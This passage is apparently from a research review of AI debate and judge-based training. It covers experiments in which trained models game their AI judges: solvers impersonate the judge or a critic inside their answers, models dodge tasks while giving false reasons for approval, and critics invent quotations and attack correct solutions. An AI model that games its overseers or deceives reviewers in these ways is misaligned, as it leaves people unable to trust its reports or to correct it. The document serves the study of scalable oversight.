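Human judges may also be biased towards the AI's answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Research guidance from the same model produced no overall improvement. The experiment didn't test multi-turn debate, but it suggests that a judge who knows which answer an AI favours may have a bias that matching the debaters' style wouldn't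 remove.

Training can make rare human errors common. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up from UK AISI, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. That fraction depends on which questions people receive. Debaters choose where a debate ends, so even if ε is 1%, they could steer nearly every debate to the 1% of questions that people get wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue similarly that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates the systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

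As a remedy, Irving proposes letting Bob replace the human's answers on a set of questions that Bob chooses, as long as the set covers no more than a fraction ε of a specified distribution. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can then win only with an argument that would still succeed despite errors on any such set.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the proposal, asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. He also worried that the questions relevant to one debate might be such a small share of all questions that Bob could replace every useful answer. Irving replied that spending more on human judgement could give some idea of ε. Alternatively, he said, developers might raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it slightly. The second method would set ε by what keeps the system useful, and that value may be too low for safety.

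### Training against fixed AI judges

Two 2026 studies show how a single system, with no opponent to answer it, learns to exploit an AI judge. Both used judges much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how easily a system could fool those models.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on its scores. They then trained three other models to answer general requests, using one of the smaller judges to supply the reward, and had the gold-standard judge score the models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

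Some of the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most models trained against them eventually received a 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge detailed marking criteria didn't prevent it either.

Some judges learned to reason from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and models trained against them earned high scores from both their training judge and the gold-standard judge. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one such model, they found that it consistently avoided the task and gave the judge false reasons to approve. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop the model from fooling it.

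The same trick worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% for creative writing, just behind the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. It scored 39.1% on a set of hard requests, while a version trained by comparing pairs of answers scored 86.2%.

The smaller judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge before training poorly predicted the results of training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge with marking criteria but no reasoning reached 89.7, yet the models trained against it got poor gold-standard scores. Models trained against a reasoning judge got high scores, although that judge's agreement was only 85.9. A judge's agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how it will score answers that training has optimised to score highly with it. The gold-standard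 scores were also misleading, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen a model that had learned to avoid its task.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the deception directly by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions and judged them without seeing the correct answers, and training favoured the solutions it accepted. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

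Zhou also tested a frozen copy of the original judge, to check that the judge hadn't just become more lenient. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong solutions the frozen copy accepted rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong solutions it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so a bias towards length doesn't explain the rise. Their mistakes were in the arithmetic. When training rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap didn't grow.

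Other judges had the same weakness. A panel of models from three developers, which had to approve a solution unanimously, still accepted 55% of the wrong ones in the most favourable of three runs. Training directly against the panel raised its acceptance of wrong solutions from 41% to 73%.

The problem was much smaller when the model could reason normally and got most answers right. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a larger Gemma model, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs.

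A change in procedure helped far more than adding judges. When told to work out the answer itself, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong solutions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed solution throughout. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a similar test on programming tasks, the procedure helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't answer alone, and Zhou notes that a second model could point out the error in those cases.

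## Debate against single-system training with a frozen judge

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues and of Zhou, the AI systems that learned to fool their judges had no opponent to point out their mistakes. To test whether an opponent would have helped, researchers have to train one system alone and another through debate, with the same judge rewarding both. Most such experiments keep the judge frozen.

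One way to compare the two methods is by the reward gap, which is how much more reward a true answer gets than a false one. Training pushes a system towards the truth only if this gap is positive. If finding the truth takes effort, the gap must also be large enough to outweigh that effort.

### One system in the speech-or-check example

Suppose a single system plays the speech-or-check game. It can give a true or false answer and defend it with a long speech or a short check. The judge approves or rejects the answer instead of picking a winner. As before, a true check always holds up, and the judge catches a false check with probability 0.6 and rejects the answer.

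The table gives the probability of approval under two judges. The biased judge approves any speech with probability 0.8 and an uncaught check with probability 0.2. The strict judge approves only uncaught checks.

| Answer | Defence | Biased judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Speech | 0.80 | 0 |
| False | Speech | 0.80 | 0 |
| True | Check | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| False | Check | 0.08 | 0.40 |

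With the biased judge, a single system does best by making a speech, which earns 0.8 whether or not the answer is true. The reward gap between true and false answers is zero, so if finding the truth takes any effort, the system does better to make something up. In debate before a judge with the same bias, both debaters make speeches, and the true side wins with probability 0.6 and the false side with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The bias cancels in debate because both sides use it equally, whereas a single system has no opponent to offset it.

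The strict judge removes this advantage. A single system now earns 1 for a true check and 0.4 for a false one, a gap of 0.6. In debate, both sides offer checks, and the true side wins with probability 0.8 and the false side with probability 0.2, which is also a gap of 0.6. The two gaps are equal for any probability *c* that the judge catches a false check. For a single system, the gap is 1 − (1 − *c*) = *c*. In debate, the true side wins with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)/2 and the false side with probability (1 − *c*)/2, so the gap is again *c*.

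Debate's lead under the biased judge also depends on the assumption that the judge learns something from two speeches side by side that it wouldn't learn from one. If the judge approved 90% of true speeches and 70% of false ones, the single system would also have a gap of 0.2. Only experiments can show how much a real judge learns from the comparison.

Now suppose the judge is a player who earns 1 for approving a true answer or rejecting a false one, and 0 otherwise. The strict rule is an equilibrium, because the system always responds with true checks and the judge is always right to approve them. But rejecting everything is also an equilibrium. The system then has no reason to be honest, and if it always gives false answers, the judge is always right to reject them.

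A debate judge has to pick a winner, so it can't reject both sides. In the worst debate equilibrium, both sides give long speeches, and the judge still finds the truth 60% of the time. The reject-everything equilibrium in single-system training is about as fragile as that one, though. If the system sometimes slips and offers a check, the judge should start approving uncaught checks unless the slips are false more than 2.5 times as often as they are true.

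### The same judge for one system and for two

In an early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained language models to win debates about long reading passages (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). AI judges answered more accurately when they judged the trained debaters. Arnesen and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained models for consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer with no opponent.

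That experiment measured the judge's answers, but a developer who trains a system through debate cares more about the system's own answers, because users usually see only those. A Google DeepMind team measured both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", a form of reward modelling in which an AI judge's approval is the reward.

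The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. When the judge model tried the problems itself, it solved about 67% of those that the team had set aside for measurement. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The team compared four ways of training:

- **Solver alone (A).** A solver writes a solution, and the judge approves or rejects it. This is reward modelling.
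- **Solver and critic (AB).** A critic attacks the solution before the judge decides.
- **Solver, critic, solver (ABA).** The solver also replies to the critic.
- **True labels.** A program rewards the solver if its final answer is correct, with no judge.

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution. If six of them approved, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both, and the judge couldn't see either role's private reasoning. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team says it would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic may therefore lie, as long as its attacks make that first answer better.

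To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth, 0 if they are unrelated to it, and −1 if they are always wrong. Let TP be the number of right answers approved, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers approved and FN the number of right answers rejected. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

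Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a judge approves all of them along with 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its verdicts are 80% accurate, but their correlation with correctness is only 0.51. A judge that approved everything would be 70% accurate and, by convention, have a correlation of 0. The team counted a falling correlation as a sign that the solver or the critic was exploiting the judge.

When the solver trained alone, the judge's approval kept rising, but the correlation fell and answer accuracy peaked and then declined. In debate, the correlation persisted for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 0.726 for the solver alone, 0.747 in debate and 0.773 with true labels. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training with true labels (0.021 of 0.047).

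The plateau matters more in practice than the two extra points. The team needed the correct answers to find the solver's peak, and nobody has them for the questions that motivate debate. A developer without them would have to guess when to stop training, and stopping late would lower the accuracy of a solver trained alone but not of one trained through debate.

Both results have weaknesses. The team puts the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but acknowledges the figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs of the solver alone with four debate runs that used different word limits or prompts, and only one run used true labels.

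Slower learning could also partly explain the plateau. To keep debate training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver, so the debate solver had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge in the same number of steps. But when the team matched solvers and critics from neighbouring points in one debate run, neither side kept improving consistently after about 40% of training, so slow learning is probably not the whole explanation.

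### How the solver won without a critic

When trained alone, the solver learned to include a verdict with its solution. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. After 60%, nearly all did.

One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile during the day, in order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the secretary type whatever is left? The solver answered 128 and added notes it had written itself, in which the critic found no flaws and the judge praised the logic. The real judge agreed, but the correct answer is 704. The solver had assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but the secretary may already have typed it, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon.

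The judge's written reasoning also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as training went on, and became more superficial. In debate, the solver still took shortcuts late in training and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't impersonate anyone.

Another finding may explain why a frozen judge is so easy to exploit. When the reward came from true labels, the solver earned much more reward on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. When the reward came from an AI judge, the difference was far smaller. The team suggests that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any question, while a piece of mathematics helps with only some. The solver also learned to exploit the judge sooner when the team trained it on only a fifth of the problems.

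### What the critic needs

A critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs where long-winded critiques dominated, accuracy collapsed, so the team penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. These limits kept the game balanced but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors at length. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game again, although the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

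The reward shaped the critic more than its instructions did. When prompted to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, the critic often conceded early in training. But it earned more when the judge rejected the solution, so by the end it rarely conceded. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems. Critics prompted to attack ended up behaving the same way.

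The same thing happened to solvers prompted to give convincing wrong answers. Their accuracy started much lower, but they learned to ignore the instruction during training and reached about the same peak as the others. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a learned goal.

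To test debate with a worse judge, the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver alone exploited this judge fastest. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and adding a reply from the solver slowed it further. With the reply, answers under the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those under the standard judge with only a critic. The reply had not improved results with the standard judge, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable.

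In debates before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver replied in capital letters with its own accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the solver's reply, so the extra turn seems to have helped by limiting the effect of the critic's false claims.

Several alternatives to a trained critic failed. Critics that the team hadn't trained did no better than having no critic. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked to choose the better one, the solver learned to exploit it faster, because the judge chose partly on things other than correctness. Making the solver set out its work in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

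The team also asked whether a different reward would improve the critic. Trained with the true labels, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. Convincing the judge of the truth was much harder, and a critic rewarded for doing so improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. Either problem would limit what debate can achieve with this judge, even when the critic can identify the right solution.

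### A critic that wins too easily

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment that used a similar design and got a more worrying result. The debaters in that experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from MATH, an older set of competition problems. Debate again led to more accurate solutions than training the solver alone, although the researchers ran each method only once. But the judge's verdicts got worse as training went on.

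In the longest version, the critic spoke twice and had the last word. It learned to call every solution inadequate, often after agreeing that the solution looked correct. This led the judge to reject more and more correct solutions.

The solver kept improving while the judge's verdicts got worse because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem, so what matters is which attempt does better. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the approval rate to 10% for right answers and 2% for wrong ones. The judge then rejects nine in ten right answers, but a right answer is still five times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward. If the attacks become persuasive enough to reduce both rates to zero, the solver has nothing left to learn from.

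The Google DeepMind team attributes much of the difference to saturation, meaning that the models had little left to learn about the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which the team thinks is why the researchers restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find. If 90% are right, it can win more than 10% of debates only by getting correct solutions rejected. When the researchers used the debaters' own model as the judge, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, and debate no longer had a clear advantage over training the solver alone.

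### Selecting answers instead of training on them

Training runs are expensive and change both players at once. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a method that involves no training and can optimize one player at a time. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

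Picking the solutions that this judge likes best imitates the first effects of training against it. The method, called best-of-*n*, draws *n* solutions at random from the 50 and keeps the judge's favourite. If a solution ranks *r*th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it is

(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

With *n* = 10, the judge's favourite of the 50 has an 18% chance of being chosen, up from 2% with no selection. Critiques go through the same process in reverse, which makes the ones most damaging to the solution more likely.

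Arcadia Alignment tested 28 problems, mainly ones that Sonnet usually got wrong. When it selected solutions by the judge's approval alone, accuracy fell on programming problems but rose by 20 points on visual grid puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the damage on the programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Replies from the solver helped further on the programming problems and grid puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs. For those proofs, letting the solver think longer was more useful than holding a debate.

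In a follow-up analysis posted under the study, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique made little difference, except on programming problems with replies. Much of the apparent benefit of an adversary may therefore have come from asking a noisy judge several times.

The averages hide differences between problems. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where it could find an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the selected critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them lowered accuracy.

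One of the successes shows how little the judge may check. The problem was to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The solver's program used a wrong formula. A weak critique and a stronger one both tested it on a star with two points, where the true answer is 5. The weak critique miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula worked there, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critique miscalculated it as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The stronger critique was right about the program despite its faulty arithmetic, which the judge had no room to work through because it had to answer with a single word.

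### One critique at judging time

A third approach leaves the solver as it is and tests only whether a critique improves the judge's verdicts. In an experiment of this kind, Elasky and colleagues found that three of five model pairings benefited from debate. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that after the researchers added mathematics problems, debate improved on consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks.

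Consultancy isn't quite the same as reward modelling, because the system goes on to argue for its answer. The closest match to reward modelling is a judge who sees the answer and nothing else. Against that baseline, the results are less favourable to debate:

| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer only | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
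| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

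The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge approves right answers and how well it rejects wrong ones. A judge that approved everything when 60.8% of answers were right would score only 0.378.

For the gpt-oss models on mathematics, debate counts as an improvement over consultancy (0.746 against 0.682), but the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. In consultancy, the system's arguments for its own answer had made the judge worse, and debate only undid that harm. That leaves four combinations in which debate clearly beats the answer-only baseline, all with the more capable pairs of models, and a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit in them.

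Replacing the judge with a stronger one had a similar effect to removing the consultant's arguments. In an earlier version of the study, a judge as capable as the debaters evaluated the transcripts from the larger Qwen programming debates. The score for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score for debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead shrank from about 14 points to 3 because the stronger judge needed less help.

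Where debate does help, the judge may simply be deferring to a better-informed critic. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must come from question difficulty, since critics make mistakes on the harder questions. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suspect that the judge often accepts the critic's view without checking it, even though it was instructed to check both sides.

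Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2024 experiment on training debaters, raised the more basic objection that this design is closer to an elaborate grading procedure than to adversarial debate, because the critic decides for itself whether to agree with the solver and both can see the critic's reasons. The researchers accept that the game isn't adversarial. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate by rewarding balanced verdicts. The researchers recalculated the results with a measure on which random guessing scores zero however balanced the guesses are, and the five improvements over consultancy remained.

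A judge can reasonably defer to the critic as long as the critic is trying to be accurate. But once training rewards the critic for rejections, the critic can exploit that deference.

### Why the experiments disagree

A critic helps train a solver if its objections widen the reward gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge who sees only the answer approves 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.1. If a critic's objections cut those rates to 70% and 40%, the gap grows to 0.3, even though the judge now rejects more right answers. If the critic can make all answers look equally bad, both rates might fall to 30%, and the gap disappears. Most of the disagreement between the experiments is about what determines these two rates.

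The task determines whether a real flaw is easier to demonstrate than an invented one. A program that fails on a particular input gives the critic something short and specific to show the judge. Flaws in a Lean proof are harder to demonstrate, because whether the proof works can depend on the exact form of results in a large library, and a judge that can't run the proof has to trust the solver or the critic. The solver's replies hurt accuracy on Lean proofs, perhaps because they persuade the judge without giving it anything more to check.

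The harder the problems, the more often the critic has a real flaw to report. In the Google DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of the solver's answers were wrong even at its best, so the critic could earn a fair amount by finding errors. The critic in the MATH experiment had to rely on bluffing much more. Word limits also made bluffing less effective for the Google DeepMind critic, while the MATH critic could write far more and, in the longest version, had two turns.

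The results on untrained critics are harder to reconcile. Arcadia Alignment got nearly all of the benefit of debate with an untrained critic, while the Google DeepMind team got none. One likely reason is that the two methods put different amounts of pressure on the solver. With best-of-*n*, the solver has already written its 50 answers and hasn't adapted them to the critic. In training, the solver meets the same critic on thousands of problems and can learn what the critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work across many questions, the kind that the solver alone discovered in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. If so, an untrained critic would be enough for light optimisation but not for a long training run. This is still a guess, because the Google DeepMind runs with untrained critics were preliminary and Arcadia Alignment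 hasn't yet compared its method with full training runs.

### What freezing the judge leaves untested

The Google DeepMind team proposes, in the post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find that source's flaws unless something prevents it. The team's experiments fit this hypothesis, but they compare debate with a form of reward modelling in which the judge is never retrained on the outputs that fooled it. This may make debate look better than it would against a more realistic alternative.

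The solver's main trick was to impersonate the judge, and late in training almost every solution did this. Anyone who read ten of these solutions would have noticed, and a judge adapting to be more accurate could have started distrusting solutions that impersonated it. The solver might then have gone back to solving problems, and much of debate's lead would have disappeared, as it does in the speech-or-check example under the strict judge. Or it might have found a subtler trick, like the model that kept fooling Liu and colleagues' judge after they rewrote the judge's instructions. An experiment with a frozen judge can't distinguish these possibilities, because the first successful trick keeps working and the solver never has to change its approach.

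Freezing the judge can also make debate look worse. The critic's capital letters and invented quotations kept working on the judge because it never learned from its verdicts to distrust them. With a judge that could learn this, it might have been possible to allow critiques longer than 150 words, so the critic could explain errors that don't fit in a short paragraph.

The Google DeepMind team changed the rules of these experiments while keeping the judges fixed. After the first critics won by writing at length, they introduced the word limits and ran the training again. In the terms of the game, the researchers acted as a leader who sees how the players respond to one rule and then commits to a better one. They also made some effort to improve the rules for the solver alone, with the paired comparisons and the numbered steps, but neither helped. The published comparison is therefore between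 the best debate rules and the best single-system rules that the team found for one judge. A judge with different weaknesses might need different rules for both.

An experiment with a frozen judge also can't show which equilibrium a strategic judge would reach. In the speech-or-check example, a judge trying to be accurate may settle on approving checks, rewarding speeches in debate, or rejecting everything a single system produces. A frozen judge keeps one policy throughout, so the experiment shows only how the systems respond to that policy.

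## What happens when the judge is retrained

Retraining can teach a judge to stop rewarding a trick that debaters have learned. A judge model that keeps training on the debaters' latest arguments acts more like a player whose goal is accuracy than like a fixed rule. How closely it resembles such a player depends on the labels, the timing of the updates and the arguments the debaters use.

### The retraining loop

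A typical version of the loop has four steps:

1. The debaters argue many questions before the current judge, and training makes winning arguments more common.
2. The developer collects new debates on questions with known answers and labels each debate with the right one.
3. The judge trains to predict those labels from the debates.
4. The debaters train against the updated judge, and the loop repeats.

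With enough data and a capable enough judge, step 3 would produce a best response to the debaters' current policies. If neither debater could then gain by changing its own policy, the judge and both debaters would be in a Nash equilibrium.

Step 2 is the hardest to carry out. It requires known answers, which is why Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed. A developer can train the judge on questions with known answers and hope the skill carries over, or use a trusted substitute for the truth, such as verdicts from humans or a stronger model. A judge trained on a substitute also learns its errors, such as accepting a false argument that fooled the labeller.

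Even with perfect labels, retraining can leave the judge and a lying debater cycling through the same strategies. Suppose the judge has time to check either a debater's arithmetic or its sources, and the liar can put its one error in either place. If the latest debates all contain false sources, the retrained judge checks sources. The liar then moves its errors to the arithmetic, and the judge catches none of them until the next update. After that update, the judge checks arithmetic and the liar returns to false sources. Training on debates from every round breaks the cycle. If the judge divides its checks in proportion to all the errors so far, the split approaches half and half, and the judge catches about half of the errors wherever the liar puts them.

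Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that pooling also works best when a single system trains on approval. They ran four rounds of reward modelling, each time retraining the reward model on the system's newest answers. A much larger model supplied the labels in place of people. Exploitation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Restarting the system from its original state each round was the safest choice, because a system continued from the previous round often kept flaws learned early. The models were small (the system had 410 million parameters), so the pattern is more informative than the size of the effects.

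Another problem is lag, since a judge always trains on arguments that already exist. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this by training judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. With three judge models and three training methods, there were nine combinations:

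- Judges trained on the older answers were less accurate on the newer ones in all nine, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.
- Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them in all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.
- The updated judges stayed close to the old ones when judging older answers, with changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

For two of the three models, updating an existing judge worked nearly as well as training a new one from scratch. The newer models had not been trained to fool these judges, so lag would probably cause larger losses in debate training than it did here.

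Singh and colleagues also compared accuracy on new answers to familiar questions with accuracy on new answers to unfamiliar ones. Accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. This drop matters for anyone who plans to train a judge on questions with known answers and then use it on questions whose answers are unknown.

The loop can also stop too early. When both sides make long speeches in the speech-or-check example, the new debates contain nothing that would correct the judge's bias. To prevent this, the developer would have to make both sides occasionally try other kinds of argument, about equally often.

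### Earlier trained judges

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a judge and debaters in parallel, using versions of Claude 2. The debaters read a long passage and argued for two possible answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't see the passage, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Each debater's reward was the judge's preference for its answer over the other, and the judge trained on the correct answers.

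On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions as the first but without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had evidently become better at reading debates rather than just memorising answers. But stronger debaters didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate, and its accuracy fell sharply when the debaters were unequal in skill, though less so after training. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so they could rebut only what they expected the other side to argue.

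To get around the shortage of labels, the update proposes training the judge on several tasks with known answers, then freezing it and training debaters on a new task. Known answers to the new task would serve only to measure whether the judge's skill had carried over.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge once, before debate training began, because it believed consultants too often. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) says the AI judge in an earlier experiment had believed consultants about 90% of the time. Consultancy therefore looked bad partly because the judge was gullible. In the new experiment, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time before fine-tuning, although they argued for the right answer only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies, which made it more accurate and its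 confidence more realistic.

The calibrated judge was still more accurate in debate (77%) than in consultancy (68%). But when it saw two consultants argue for opposite answers side by side, its accuracy was 75%, so most of debate's advantage came from seeing both sides and little from rebuttal. With training, debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. A debater's success with this judge almost perfectly predicted its success with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

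The judge never trained on transcripts from these debaters, so the experiment shows the effect of starting with a better judge, not of updating it. Neither experiment involved retraining a consultancy judge on what the consultants had learned to say.

### Debate and consultancy with image classifiers

A 2026 experiment made that comparison using the pixel game of Irving and colleagues. The judge is a small image classifier that sees 4 of the 36 squares in an image. In consultancy, one agent sees the whole image, names a class (such as "7" or "shirt") and reveals the four squares that best support it. In debate, a proposer names a class, and then the proposer and an opponent each reveal two squares. They either take one turn each or alternate over four turns.

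The agents search for the choices that the current judge will reward most, rather than learning them, so there is no doubt that they are playing well. The experimenters measured how often the judge's verdict was correct and how often the named class was correct, which is what a user would care about.

The experiments used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and colour photographs. They also used an altered version of each set, in which every class had the same average and the same correlations between pixels, so that the judge couldn't rely on simple differences between classes.

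#### With a frozen judge

The frozen judge had trained on randomly chosen squares. To vary how hard the agents optimised against it, the experimenters used a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the options instead of always taking the best one. No option is then more than 1/*q* times as likely to be picked as it would be under random choice. With *q* at 1%, for example, a set of squares that fools the judge is at most 100 times as likely to appear as it would be by chance.

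At the weak extreme, the squares are random and the agent names the class the judge would favour on average over all possible sets of squares. At the strong extreme, the agents play perfectly. The table gives percentage accuracy for two-turn debates.

| Images | Random squares: named class | Consultancy, perfect play: named class and verdict | Debate, perfect play: named class | Debate, perfect play: verdict |
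|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 88.8 |
| Digits, altered | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 72.8 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 62.1 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 32.2 |

Under perfect play, the named class was correct more often in debate than in consultancy on all six sets, by about 5 to 23 points. The consultant's answers got worse as it optimised harder, because it could find rare combinations of squares that made the judge confident in the wrong class. In debate, the opponent chose half of the squares and could disrupt those combinations.

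Debate hardly improved on random squares and did worse on three of the sets. When the experimenters used the best level of optimisation for each protocol, debate's lead shrank to between 0.4 and 2.9 points. The opponent seems to have prevented exploitation without adding much information. A developer with this judge could have got most of the benefit by averaging its outputs over many random views of the image.

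#### With a retrained judge

The experimenters then trained a separate judge for each protocol. At every step, the agents searched for their best play against the current judge, and the judge adjusted slightly towards the true class. The judge now also saw which classes the agents had named. The experimenters tried three scoring rules for debate, which differed in whether and when the opponent also had to name a class. The table shows how often the proposer or consultant named the correct class.

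| Protocol | Digits | Clothing, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two turns | 93.4–94.1% | 75.4–76.2% |
| Debate, four turns | 88.3–88.9% | 65.5–67.5% |

The judge's verdicts were almost exactly as accurate as the named classes in every case. Retraining the judge turned debate's clear lead into a tie when debates had two turns, and put consultancy well ahead when they had four. The experimenters found no clear explanation for the poor results of longer debates. On the altered clothing images, consultancy did about 25 points better than with the frozen judge, while two-turn debate gained only 2 or 3 points. Debate had mostly provided protection from errors that retraining could remove.

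The two tables also differ in how thoroughly the agents searched. The frozen judge faced agents who considered all 58,905 possible sets of squares, while the retrained judges faced agents who sampled 1,296 plays per image. A follow-up run suggests that the less thorough search doesn't explain why consultancy recovered. With retrained judges on the altered clothing images, raising the consultant's search from 324 sets to 1,296 increased accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%, and a similar change helped on photographs. More optimisation had made the consultant less honest with the frozen judge, but it helped with retrained judges, at least up to that limit.

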